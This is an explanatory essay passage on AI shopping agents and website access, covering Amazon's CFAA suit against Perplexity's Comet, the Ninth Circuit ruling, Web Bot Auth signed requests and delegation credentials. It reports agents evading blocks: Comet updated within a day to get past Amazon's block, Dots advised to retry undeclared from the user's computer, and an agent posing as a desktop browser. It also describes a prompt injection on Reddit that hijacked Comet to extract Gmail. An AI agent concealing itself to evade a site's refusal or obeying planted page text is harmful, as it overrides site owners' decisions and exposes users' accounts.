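The brief also describes tools that a site might want to forbid for its own convenience. In 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of Friendly, a browser that changes how Facebook looks. ProPublica's journalists used a program that simulated an Amazon shopper and found that Amazon's algorithm was hiding the best deals from many customers. A site that could veto its visitors' tools could block such investigations. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, and the American Civil Liberties Union raised the same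 worry in a separate brief. According to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), research tools often rely on volunteers who share access to their accounts, much as Comet relies on its users.

These examples make a stronger case against giving websites a veto over agents than against requiring agents to identify themselves. A law could require identification and also forbid a shop to favour its own agent over a competitor's. Without a ban on favouritism, an agent that identifies itself depends on the shop's goodwill, and Perplexity can hardly be expected to rely on Amazon's when Amazon sells a rival assistant. But concealment also hurts shops that would gladly admit Ana's agent. A volunteer software project usually has no rival product to protect, so competition is little excuse for an agent to hide its identity there.

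### From a user-agent string to a lawsuit

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet existed. Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter he wrote as Amazon's lawyer, says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. The feature, "Buy with Pro", risked making returns difficult because the orders were not placed through customers' own accounts. Kaba says Perplexity stopped and agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

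Comet uses the customer's own account instead. Kaba says that Amazon noticed the assistant operating in its store in early August 2025 under Chrome's user-agent string, and that Perplexity refused to identify it. Amazon then blocked the assistant. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block.

Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string is weaker evidence of deceit than Amazon suggests. Sites have long switched off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers copy the names of older ones. Chrome's own string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari" for this reason. Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi and Brave, which build on the same open-source code as Chrome and Comet, often send Chrome's string too. But compatibility would not explain an update released within a day of the block. If Kaba's account is right, Perplexity knew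 by then that Amazon was refusing its assistant on purpose.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses.

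On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to show it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. She relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which concerned a service that collected people's social media updates in one place with their consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under that case, a site may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and the company breaks the law if it continues after a cease-and-desist letter.

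The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. Perplexity argued on appeal that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

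Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reports that the judges pushed back at the hearing on 11 June when Perplexity likened a request to Comet to a search in Safari or Chrome. Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested another one, reported by Stockopedia, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

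### Who "accesses" a computer

On 4 August 2026 the panel ruled for Perplexity and vacated the injunction. No federal appeals court had previously decided how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win, because the person who "accessed" its computers was the customer.

When Ana tells Comet's assistant to find running shoes on Amazon, the assistant takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. A model there works out the next step and returns an instruction, such as to click a certain button. The assistant follows it on Ana's computer, and her browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. McSherry and colleagues say that her password stays on her device and that the browser handles her login cookie as Chrome or Firefox would. The court concluded that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

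According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges also rejected the idea that Perplexity entered Amazon's computers by means of the assistant. They did not think Perplexity gained entry to Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word covers people and companies but not software. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is.

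A tool can have more than one user, though, so this description alone doesn't make the agent Ana's tool rather than Perplexity's. At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that Ana was not acting alone, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity. The court based its answer on the facts that Ana gave the order and that the request left from her machine.

Those facts also let the judges distinguish the case from *Power Ventures*, in which the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Ropes & Gray notes that the earlier court had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's servers and had focused on whether it was authorised. The panel found Comet closer to BrandTotal's browser extension, which had collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. Comet's assistant does more than that extension did, but its maker's servers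 likewise have no direct contact with the site.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's theory, customers could have faced criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access, which the judges thought was too far removed from the purpose of a law against hacking.

The Californian claim failed for the same reason, though the reasoning fits California's law less well. That law defines access to include instructing a computer and causing input to it, and Perplexity's servers do send instructions that end in clicks on Amazon's site. The panel answered that the law still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user. Another court could plausibly conclude that Ana and Perplexity both caused it.

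On the remaining tests for an injunction, the panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that Amazon had complained, among other things, that the assistant might not pick the best price or product. The judges put more weight on the customer's interest, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

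EFF had offered the court another way to reach the same result. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that nobody needs authorisation to read web pages that are open to everyone, and most of Amazon's pages are open. But that argument covers the page with the shoes, not Ana's order history or the checkout, which are behind a login. The panel decided the case on access instead, which protected Perplexity on the pages behind the login too.

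### What Amazon can still do

The ruling covers only Amazon's chances of winning, and the judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. It argued that the decision had weakened site owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (petition quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon's suit continues in the district court. HaystackID notes that the panel did not rule on a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, which Amazon had not pressed on appeal.

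Even a final defeat under the CFAA would not oblige Amazon to serve agents. The statute would have given Amazon a court order, damages and the threat of prosecution, but Amazon can program its servers to refuse a request without any of these. The ruling gives Comet no right to a reply, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks after the decision. But Amazon has probably lost its strongest legal remedy against a company that works around a block from the user's own device, so it may have to keep finding new ways to recognise the agent.

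The panel also said, in a footnote, that its decision does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. If Ana has agreed not to use an undeclared agent, Amazon may be able to close her account or sue her for breach of contract, even though she hasn't hacked anything. A contract claim worked for LinkedIn against hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit under the CFAA, but the district court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

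Amazon's position is more awkward than LinkedIn's because hiQ collected the data itself, while the footnote concerns Amazon's users, who are customers it wants to keep. Amazon could try other claims against Perplexity that the court left open. Wilson Sonsini lists trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here the servers), tortious interference, and the copyright law against bypassing technical protections.

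Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns in comments published with McCarthy's post that relying on contracts could expose people to serious legal risks by accident, because they would have to check the terms of every site they visited. But he finds no easy answer, because he also thinks server owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic, and he asks why the law should not back a wish that Amazon had stated so clearly.

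### When the agent is less like a browser

Comparing the assistant to a browser works best for the kind of shopper the Ninth Circuit had in mind, who sits at her own computer, uses her own account, asks for a particular item, and can watch the assistant look for it. The shop receives much the same requests as it would if she clicked the buttons herself.

Even here, the agent differs from a screen reader in that text on the page can change what it does. A language model receives its user's instructions and the page's contents as a single stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. In an example from Educated Guesswork, a user asks for the cheapest hotel room, but a hidden message on a hotel's page says the user now wants a big suite. The browser company Brave demonstrated the problem by planting instructions on a Reddit page. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the instructions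 let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from Gmail.

So a stranger may be directing Ana's tool. Educated Guesswork replies that ordinary browsers have exploitable bugs too, and asks whether Amazon worries about vendors who are slow to fix them. It concedes that shoppers could become worthwhile targets if these attacks proved easy and cheap. A line of text identifying the agent would let a shop ask Ana to confirm an unusual order, though it would not prevent the attack itself.

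Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines communicate with the shop directly. This means the first step of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning fails, and *Power Ventures* may apply. If it does, Ana's consent would not be enough once the shop had objected. Cooley warns that agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry a greater legal risk. "Buy with Pro" would be harder still to defend as the customer's tool, because Perplexity supplied the account as well.

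Ana may not see why this should matter, since she gives the same order and receives the same shoes. Courts have sometimes agreed with her. Goldman cites the *Cablevision* case, in which a company stored television recordings for its customers, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Location can also mislead in the other direction. A browser's maker could send its own commands through Ana's laptop for purposes she knew nothing about, and every request would still come from her address. *Educated Guesswork* doesn't accuse Perplexity of this but shows that it is technically possible.

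The machine's location is therefore a poor guide to who is in charge, and a legal test based on it can make agents harder for shops to identify. Wilson Sonsini advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' sites. A maker that follows this advice moves the agent's traffic onto customers' devices (an option Dots already has), where shops have the most trouble distinguishing it from the customers' own traffic.

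Suppose Ana tells OpenClaw on her laptop to buy a certain pair of shoes from a certain shop if the price falls below $100, and it buys them at three in the morning while she is asleep. She chose the shoes, the shop and the condition, so the agent is as much her tool as an alarm clock. But suppose instead that OpenClaw wakes on a schedule with only a general instruction to deal with anything urgent. The model reads an email about a race on Saturday, opens an account at a shop Ana has never heard of and orders shoes. The requests go through her laptop as before, but she didn't direct any of these specific acts.

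The CFAA applies only to intentional access, and Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. If the agent has none, Ana was asleep and OpenClaw's developers knew nothing about her errands, it is hard to say who intentionally accessed the shop's computers. Cooley notes that the panel left open the possibility of a different result for more autonomous agents. But when OpenClaw runs at Ana's home, greater autonomy makes the access less clearly her act and doesn't make it anyone else's. Liability for the unwanted shoes is a separate question.

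**Agents run as experiments.** Someone might give an agent its own accounts and leave it running to see what it does. On the tool view, the experimenter can still count as the user, and the agent's visits as the experimenter's own. But much of the argument for admitting agents relied on users like Ana, who has an account, an errand and perhaps a disability that makes websites hard to use. That argument is weaker for an experimenter who is only curious.

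A volunteer project can also fully accept that an agent is like a browser and still turn this agent away. Using a browser doesn't give anyone a right to a volunteer's time, and an agent that is only a tool can't give its user any right the user didn't already have.

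## The case for signed requests

Suppose a shop is happy to serve Ana's agent but can't tell it from a reseller's bot that imitates it. Supporters of signed requests want each operator to sign its agent's requests with a cryptographic signature that an imitator can't produce. The shop would then know whose agent had arrived, and could admit, limit or refuse it.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the leading scheme, Web Bot Auth. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

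People who disagree about whether sites may refuse agents can all use signed requests. Amazon could use signatures to recognise Muse and refuse it, while a small shop could use them to admit Muse and keep out its imitators. Signing also costs small operators little. Google can publish its crawler's network addresses, but Meunier and Major point out that a small operator often rents its addresses from a cloud company. Buying its own block of addresses is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. An operator could agree a secret with each site, but that works only for a few partners. A signature requires no earlier contact between the operator and the site.

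### How an agent signs a request

The operator's software first generates a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. The public key can be used to check a signature but not to make one, so it is safe to publish. The operator lists its public keys in a file called the key directory, at a standard place on its own website. OpenAI keeps its directory on chatgpt.com, for example.

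When the agent asks for a page, the operator's software computes a signature from the private key and certain parts of the request. Below is a simplified request that Ana's agent might send for a pair of shoes, with agents.example as an invented operator. A real request writes the times as counts of seconds and gives the operator's full web address.

```
GET /shoes/trail-42
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="agents.example"
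Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent")
    created=10:00  expires=10:05  keyid="k7Qx"  tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1="mZ4tR9..."
```

| Part of the request | What it means |
|---|---|
| GET /shoes/trail-42 | The agent wants to read this page. "GET" is the method and the rest is the path. |
| Host | The site the agent is asking, which the standard calls the "authority" |
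| Signature-Agent | Where the operator publishes its public keys |
| The list in brackets | The parts that the signature covers: the method, the site, the path and the operator's address |
| created, expires | When the agent signed the request, and when the signature stops being valid |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key, which tells the shop which key in the directory to use |
| tag | A label that separates Web Bot Auth from other uses of signatures |
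| Signature | The signature itself |

A request can carry more than one signature, so the label "sig1" ties the three signature lines together. The signature also covers the times, the key's fingerprint and the tag, so nobody can extend the expiry time after signing.

An operator can sign less than this and still follow the draft. Meunier and Major require the signature to cover the site (or the full address of the page) and the operator's address, along with the times, fingerprint and tag. They recommend also signing the method and the path, to limit what the signature can be used for, and having it expire within 24 hours.

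### What the shop checks

The shop can check the signature itself or have a company that handles its traffic, such as Cloudflare, check it using the same steps.

1. The shop reads the three signature lines. If it can't parse them, it may reply with an error.
2. It looks at the tag, the times and the list of covered parts, and rejects a signature that has expired or that covers too little.
3. It looks for the key's fingerprint among the keys it has saved for agents.example. If the key isn't there, the shop fetches the directory from that address over an encrypted connection.
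4. It takes the covered parts from the request it actually received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches them.

In the third step, the shop has to store each key together with the address that published it. Suppose an impostor publishes a key at its own address and sends the shop a request that gives that address, so the shop saves the key. The impostor then sends a second request, signed with the same key, that gives OpenAI's address. A shop that searches its saved keys by fingerprint alone will find a match and record the visitor as OpenAI's. Meunier and Major note that the real owner of the address can't detect this, because the shop never fetches the owner's directory.

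The shop may find the signature valid or invalid, or it may be unable to decide, for instance because the operator's directory is offline. The draft advises sending undecided requests through the shop's ordinary bot checks. If shops treated these requests as fakes, a single server failure could lock out all of an operator's agents, and if they treated them as genuine, an impostor could get in by naming an address that doesn't answer.

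**An altered request** fails in the fourth step. If someone intercepts the agent's request and changes the path to point to Ana's order history instead of the shoes, the signature no longer matches. The same happens if a dishonest shop forwards the request to Ana's bank, because the signature covers the shop's name.

A copied request is harder to stop. Someone who obtains an exact copy, perhaps from a carelessly kept server log, can resend it to the same shop, and it will pass every check until the signature expires at 10:05. The shop can also ask for a nonce, a number that the agent uses only once, and refuse any request that repeats one. But the draft doesn't require nonces, and a shop that uses them has to store each one until the signature expires.

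The damage someone can do with a copied signature depends on what the operator signed. If the signature covers only the site's name, the copier can attach it to any request to that site, including one that places an order. Even a signature that covers the method and path doesn't cover the request body, which holds the delivery address in an order form. To cover the body, the agent has to add a digest of it and sign that too. Meunier and Major left the digest optional because most automated requests only read pages.

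A stolen private key is more serious, since the thief can sign new requests. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting it until the site's saved copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day.

### What a valid signature proves

If all the checks succeed, the shop knows that someone who holds a key published at agents.example signed those parts of the request, but not who runs agents.example. A fraudster can register a name that looks like OpenAI's, publish a key there and send valid signatures. An operator with a bad record can also start again at a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

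The signature also doesn't identify the user. Requests from Ezra's password guesser would have valid signatures, just as a request for shoes would. Cloudflare's hashed user ID can single out one account, but it is separate from the signature. The signature doesn't show that Ana authorized a purchase or that the agent's purpose is harmless. The draft excludes both human users and delegation from its scope.

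Sometimes the signature doesn't identify the company that made the agent. Browserbase rents out cloud browsers that many companies' agents can use. If Browserbase signs the requests, a shop can recognise Browserbase but may not know whose agent is using the browser. The draft lets the agent and the remote browser each add a signature. Together, the signatures show that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

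These limits matter less to a newspaper that wants to slow down one operator's agents, since it only needs to recognise the operator. They matter more to a bank that wants to know whether Ana approved a transfer, because it can learn almost nothing about that from the signature.

### Who signs and who verifies

OpenAI signs the requests from its cloud browser, which ChatGPT uses for web tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, Akamai, Cloudflare, the bot-detection company HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel all verify these signatures automatically. Sites on Vercel don't have to change anything to admit the browser, while customers of the other three have to set a rule that allows it. Other sites can fetch the public key and check the signatures themselves.

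Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks for them. But Google tells sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and user-agent strings for now.

Maynard describes Muse as an agent that gives sites no verifiable identity, but this seems to be changing. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome found that Meta had begun to sign some of Muse's requests around 12 October, without announcing it. Few requests were signed when DataDome looked, so Maynard's description still fits most requests a shop would see.

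A shop can trust a request that carries Meta's signature, but it can't reject an unsigned one as an imitation, because the real Muse still sends some requests unsigned. Sites can't use the signature to block Muse's imitators until Meta signs every Muse request and tells sites that it does.

It is harder to see how OpenClaw would take part. The protocol doesn't depend on the network address, so an agent can sign requests from a laptop or a data centre. Block, the payments company, has adopted Web Bot Auth for Goose, an open-source agent it designed to run locally. But a program that anyone can download can't safely contain a shared private key, because anyone could copy the key. Each OpenClaw user could publish their own key, but a site could then use it to follow one household around the web. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to a particular person for this reason.

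The standard isn't finished. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* says the IETF's working group adopted the draft in September 2026 as its first document. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it, and details can change before it becomes a standard. The format of the operator's address has already changed, though sites may still accept the format that older software uses. The IETF also hasn't yet registered the standard location for key directories.

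### Lists of approved agents

A shop that receives a valid signature from agents.example still has to decide whether to trust agents.example. Few shops will investigate every operator that sends them requests, so the companies that filter their traffic keep lists of operators.

Cloudflare has two lists, an older one for verified bots and a newer one for "signed agents", which Lee announced in *The age of agents* in August 2025. The verified bots include crawlers that work for their own operator, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, whereas users direct signed agents. To join the newer list, an agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy and send signed requests that Cloudflare can check, and someone must submit an application for it. The first four agents on the list were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

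Critics say such lists make a few network companies into gatekeepers. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a blog post that argues for a decentralised web of agents, supports the signatures but objects to what Cloudflare has built on them. It says an operator must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic to be listed, and that Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic goes quiet. Cloudflare then checks the signature, supplies the rules that act on it, and sells the tools that report the results. The post calls this quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for everyone else.

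The traffic requirement could hurt new agents most. Unlike OpenAI, a start-up may need a place on the list before large sites will let its agent in, but may also need access to those sites before the agent has enough traffic to get on the list.

Lee's post contains much of what Cloudflare could say in its defence, though she wasn't replying to this objection. Cloudflare's customers had asked for finer control over which agents to admit, and each customer sets its own rules. The directory is public, so anyone can see how Cloudflare has classified an agent and how much traffic it sends. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* makes a similar case. Akamai verifies the signature, and its customers decide whether to allow, delay, challenge or block the agent. Akamai also says sites no longer need fixed lists or private partnerships to validate bots, because they can find an operator's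 keys automatically.

The draft lets a shop verify any operator directly, and several competing companies already verify signatures, which answers the charge that nobody can take part without Cloudflare's approval. According to specification.website, Web Bot Auth is no longer one vendor's proposal, because the IETF group now controls the text.

An open standard is a weaker answer to concerns about influence. According to specification.website, most sites are also expected to get Web Bot Auth through the company that delivers their pages, before they touch any code. A shop owner who has never heard of Web Bot Auth will probably keep the default settings, so the company that chooses them has a good deal of power over which agents can work, even if the standard is open. Agent Community's proposed neutral directory would help, particularly if a new agent could join without a minimum amount of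 traffic, though someone would still have to keep fraudsters out.

### Why an honest operator might not sign

A signed request identifies the visitor as an agent for certain, which can help or hurt the agent depending on whether the site wants agents. Lee notes that Cloudflare's own remote browser, which signs its requests, always gets a bot score of 1, the score Cloudflare gives when it is most certain a visit is automated. A site that blocks low scores without exempting signed agents will always block this browser, while an undeclared agent in an ordinary browser might go unnoticed.

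The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this can work against an operator that would otherwise prefer to sign. The operator's agents try to make one purchase at each of 1,000 shops, which fall into four groups.

| What the shop does | Number of shops | Purchases if the agent signs | Purchases if it stays undeclared | Purchases if it signs, then retries undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
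| Admits signed agents and misses undeclared ones | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Admits signed agents but catches undeclared ones | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Blocks signed agents but misses undeclared ones | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Blocks signed agents and catches undeclared ones | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **600** | **800** | **900** |

The operator makes 200 fewer purchases by signing. The first and last groups treat the agent the same way whether it signs or not, so they don't affect the choice. Signing lets the agent buy from the 100 shops in the second group but not from the 300 in the third. An honest operator therefore does better by signing only if the second group is larger than the third.

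A shop that catches an undeclared agent might also lock Ana's account, and its lawyers might write to the operator. Suppose each completed purchase is worth $1 to the operator, and each time a shop catches an undeclared agent costs the operator *c* dollars. An agent that never signs makes 800 purchases and gets caught at 200 shops, so it earns 800 − 200*c* dollars. An agent that always signs earns $600, so signing is better when *c* is greater than 1.

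An agent that signs first and hides only after a refusal is harder to deter. It makes 900 purchases and gets caught at 100 shops, so its total is 900 − 100*c*, which beats honest signing until *c* reaches $3. The operator gets the benefits of signing at shops that welcome agents and loses little at the others.

However, Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* warns that legitimate agents that cannot authenticate themselves may end up in the same category as scrapers and password thieves. If detection improves, shops will move from the third group to the fourth. In the example, if 200 shops moved, the undeclared agent would drop to 600 purchases, the same as the signed one, but the retrying agent would still make 700.

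### The retry from Ana's computer

OpenAI's reported advice to users of its Dots agents looks a lot like the last column of the table. Under that advice, a dot signs its requests in the cloud browser. If it is blocked, it retries from the user's own computer, where, according to Maynard, it does not declare itself.

For a shop in the third group, the block then achieves very little, because the agent it refused comes back in a form that the shop can no longer identify. The shop might notice that Ana's account has moved from OpenAI's cloud to Chrome on a home connection, but it would see the same change if Ana had given up on the agent and bought the shoes herself.

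OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that each website ultimately decides whether to allow the browser, and advises users whose task is blocked to try another site or open the page in their own browser. A user who follows this advice respects the shop's refusal of agents, whereas the advice for dots has an agent try the shop again by another route.

The dot differs from the agent in the example because it needs Ana's help. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* reports that a user must explicitly permit a dot to work on the user's own machine. If only a third of users gave permission after a refusal, the retry would succeed at 100 of the 300 shops, and the total would be 700 purchases instead of 900, fewer than the 800 made by an agent that never signs. Signing with a retry leads to more purchases than never signing only if more than two-thirds of users give permission.

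OpenAI may also have a more innocent reason for the advice. If old anti-bot software blocked the dot by accident, a retry from Ana's laptop would give the shop a sale it wanted. But the same retry also gets past shops that deliberately refuse agents. OpenAI could reduce this conflict by signing the requests a dot sends from Ana's computer, perhaps by having its servers add the signature. A shop with crude filters might then let the dot in because of its home IP address, and a shop that refuses agents could still recognise it.

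None of this shows how strong the incentive is in practice, which would require comparing the same agent's success with and without a signature on the same sites. Muse's history only partly fits the argument, since Meta launched the agent without signatures and millions of people downloaded it. The signing test began about three weeks after Amazon's block, which might mean refusals can push an operator towards signing, though Meta hasn't explained its reasons.

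Sites can change the incentive by treating signed agents better than unsigned ones. Maynard advises them to make verification "the path to 'yes'". If all 300 shops in the third group began to admit signed agents, a signed agent would succeed at 900 shops and an undeclared one at 800, and the retry would add no more shops.

A stricter approach is to refuse any agent that doesn't sign its requests. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, proposes "No signature, no entry" for agents that ask a service to do something. The rule could work at an entry point built only for software. On an ordinary web page it would shut out most human customers, because their browsers don't sign requests either. Meunier and Major state that a site can't infer anything from a missing signature about who sent the request, whether person or machine.

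Some agents will still not declare themselves, so Loosemore also recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the person. These limits protect a service even if it never learns it was dealing with an agent.

Banks have less room to reward signing, because JPMorgan's objection to shared credentials applies whether or not the software has signed its name.

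## The case for proof of whom an agent acts for

JPMorgan objects to any agent that logs in with a customer's password, because the agent can then do whatever the customer can. Supporters of delegation credentials would instead have a customer such as Ana sign a statement that lets one particular agent spend up to $120 on running shoes in the next 24 hours. The shop would check the statement before taking the order. If the agent tried to buy a television or change her delivery address, the shop could refuse, even though the agent was hers.

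Websites need proof of whom an agent acts for even when the model behaves well. Developers can train a model to follow its user faithfully, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such training can't assure a shop that a person will be held accountable if the user tells the agent to do something illegal. For that assurance, the shop needs something outside the model that it can inspect.

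Most agent visits wouldn't need proof of whom the agent acts for. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports on a sample of 281,627 agent visits that the security company Cequence collected in mid-October. In 85%, the agent was reading pages or comparing products, and in about one in seven it went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. A shop could let agents browse without proof and require it only at login and checkout.

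Cequence also found an agent that signed in to customers' accounts at a large telecoms carrier, completed multi-factor authentication and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as a desktop browser. The carrier monitored the traffic but let it continue. It could judge the agent only by its behaviour and had no record of what the customers had asked for.

### Three credentials for one pair of shoes

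*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for proving whom an agent acts for. A site should be able to verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action.

The design extends two standards that sites already use for logins. OAuth 2.0 lets users give one service limited access to their account on another. For example, a calendar app can read a user's itinerary from an airline without learning the airline password. OpenID Connect adds a login provider, such as Google, that confirms who the user is.

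South and colleagues use three signed pieces of data, which they call tokens:

- The user's ID token carries information about Ana. Her login provider signs it, as it does for an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can also describe what it is able to do and where it tends to fail.
- The delegation token is the grant itself. Ana signs it, and it refers to both of the other tokens.

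Ana first logs in to her provider and registers the agent there, which the agent's vendor could do for her in the background. She then signs the grant. A simplified version might look like this, with invented names and values:

```
User:        digest of Ana's ID token      7f3a...
Agent:       digest of the agent-ID token  c81e...
May do:      buy one pair of running shoes
Where:       shop.example
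Limit:       $120 in total, including delivery
Valid:       Monday 10:00 to Tuesday 10:00
Status at:   login.example/grants/5519
Signature:   made with Ana's private key
```

A digest is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and any change to the data changes the digest. The two digests tie this grant to Ana and to this agent. Nobody can raise the limit to $1,200 without her private key, which software on her phone could hold.

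When the agent reaches the checkout, it presents all three tokens. The shop then makes these checks:

1. It uses the login provider's published key to check the ID token, and confirms that a provider it trusts has registered the agent.
2. It checks Ana's signature on the grant and compares the two digests with the tokens it has received.
3. It has the agent prove that it holds the private key belonging to the agent-ID token. Without this step, a thief could copy all three tokens and present them from another agent.
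4. It compares the order with the grant. One pair of running shoes for $95 on Monday afternoon passes, and two pairs or a $130 pair fail.
5. It asks the status address whether Ana has withdrawn the grant.

The shop can now see from its records that an agent placed the order, whom the agent acted for, and on what terms. If Ana later disputes a second pair of shoes, the shop can check whether she allowed one pair or two, but who pays is still a legal question.

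The scheme also suits people who run OpenClaw at home. They have no company to sign for their agents under Web Bot Auth, but the important signature in this scheme is the user's own, as in Ana's case. South and colleagues say the design can work for self-hosted agents as well as for those of large vendors.

However, a grant limits an agent only if the agent has no other way into the account. If OpenClaw is driving Ana's own signed-in Chrome, it can ignore the grant and order anything. Delegation therefore does little until agents stop holding passwords and login cookies, or until shops ask Ana to confirm again at the checkout. Banks are better placed than shops to insist on this, since several have already closed their login pages to agents.

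The design also relies on the shop to enforce a limit that protects Ana, and the shop might earn more by overlooking it. South and colleagues acknowledge that a third party's reliability can become the critical point of failure. A cap on the payment side avoids this problem. Verdict's *Cloudflare launches identity and payment tools for AI agent activity* describes wallets that let the owner set daily and per-transaction limits for an agent and list the merchants it may pay. Such a wallet would block a $130 payment even if the shop had checked nothing. The shop's check is still needed, though, because the wallet can't check whether the agent is buying shoes or socks.

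### Passing the grant on and taking it back

Suppose Ana's agent finds a $95 pair and hands the purchase to a second agent that specialises in checkouts. The second agent needs less authority than the first. Its grant might cover one pair of that model in size 39, from the same shop, for at most $95, until four o'clock that afternoon. To verify the order, the shop would check both grants and confirm that every limit in the second falls within Ana's. A second grant for $150, or one that lasted until Wednesday, would fail this check.

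South and colleagues describe a more conversational version of this handover. The first agent explains the task and its limits in ordinary language. The second replies with a structured statement of how it understood them, which Ana or the first agent approves and logs. After acting, the second agent supplies a receipt for what it did. This suits companies whose systems use different formats, but the second agent may misread the limits and the first may approve the mistake.

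Narrowing each grant also doesn't limit the total. If Ana's agent lets each of two helpers spend $95, both grants are smaller than hers, but together they allow $190, so something has to keep a running count of the spending.

A grant is simpler to withdraw than a shared password. At 15:00 Ana decides to keep her old shoes and tells her provider to cancel the grant. A shop that checks the status address at 15:01 learns that the grant has ended and refuses the order. The second agent's grant should end too, which is another reason for the shop to check both. If Ana had shared her password instead, she would have to change it, which would lock out every other app and agent that used it.

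A shop may not check the grant's status every time. If it saved the answer "still valid" at 14:50 and keeps answers for half an hour, it will accept the order until 15:20 without checking again. As a fallback, the grant expires at ten on Tuesday morning, even if the status address is offline and Ana has forgotten about it. An agent could also present its tokens without going through the full login procedure, but South and colleagues warn that this gives less assurance that the tokens are fresh.

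### Tying the approval to one purchase

Ana's grant covers any running shoes up to $120, so it doesn't show that she approved the pair the agent bought. Payment companies want a record that links her permission to a particular basket and charge.

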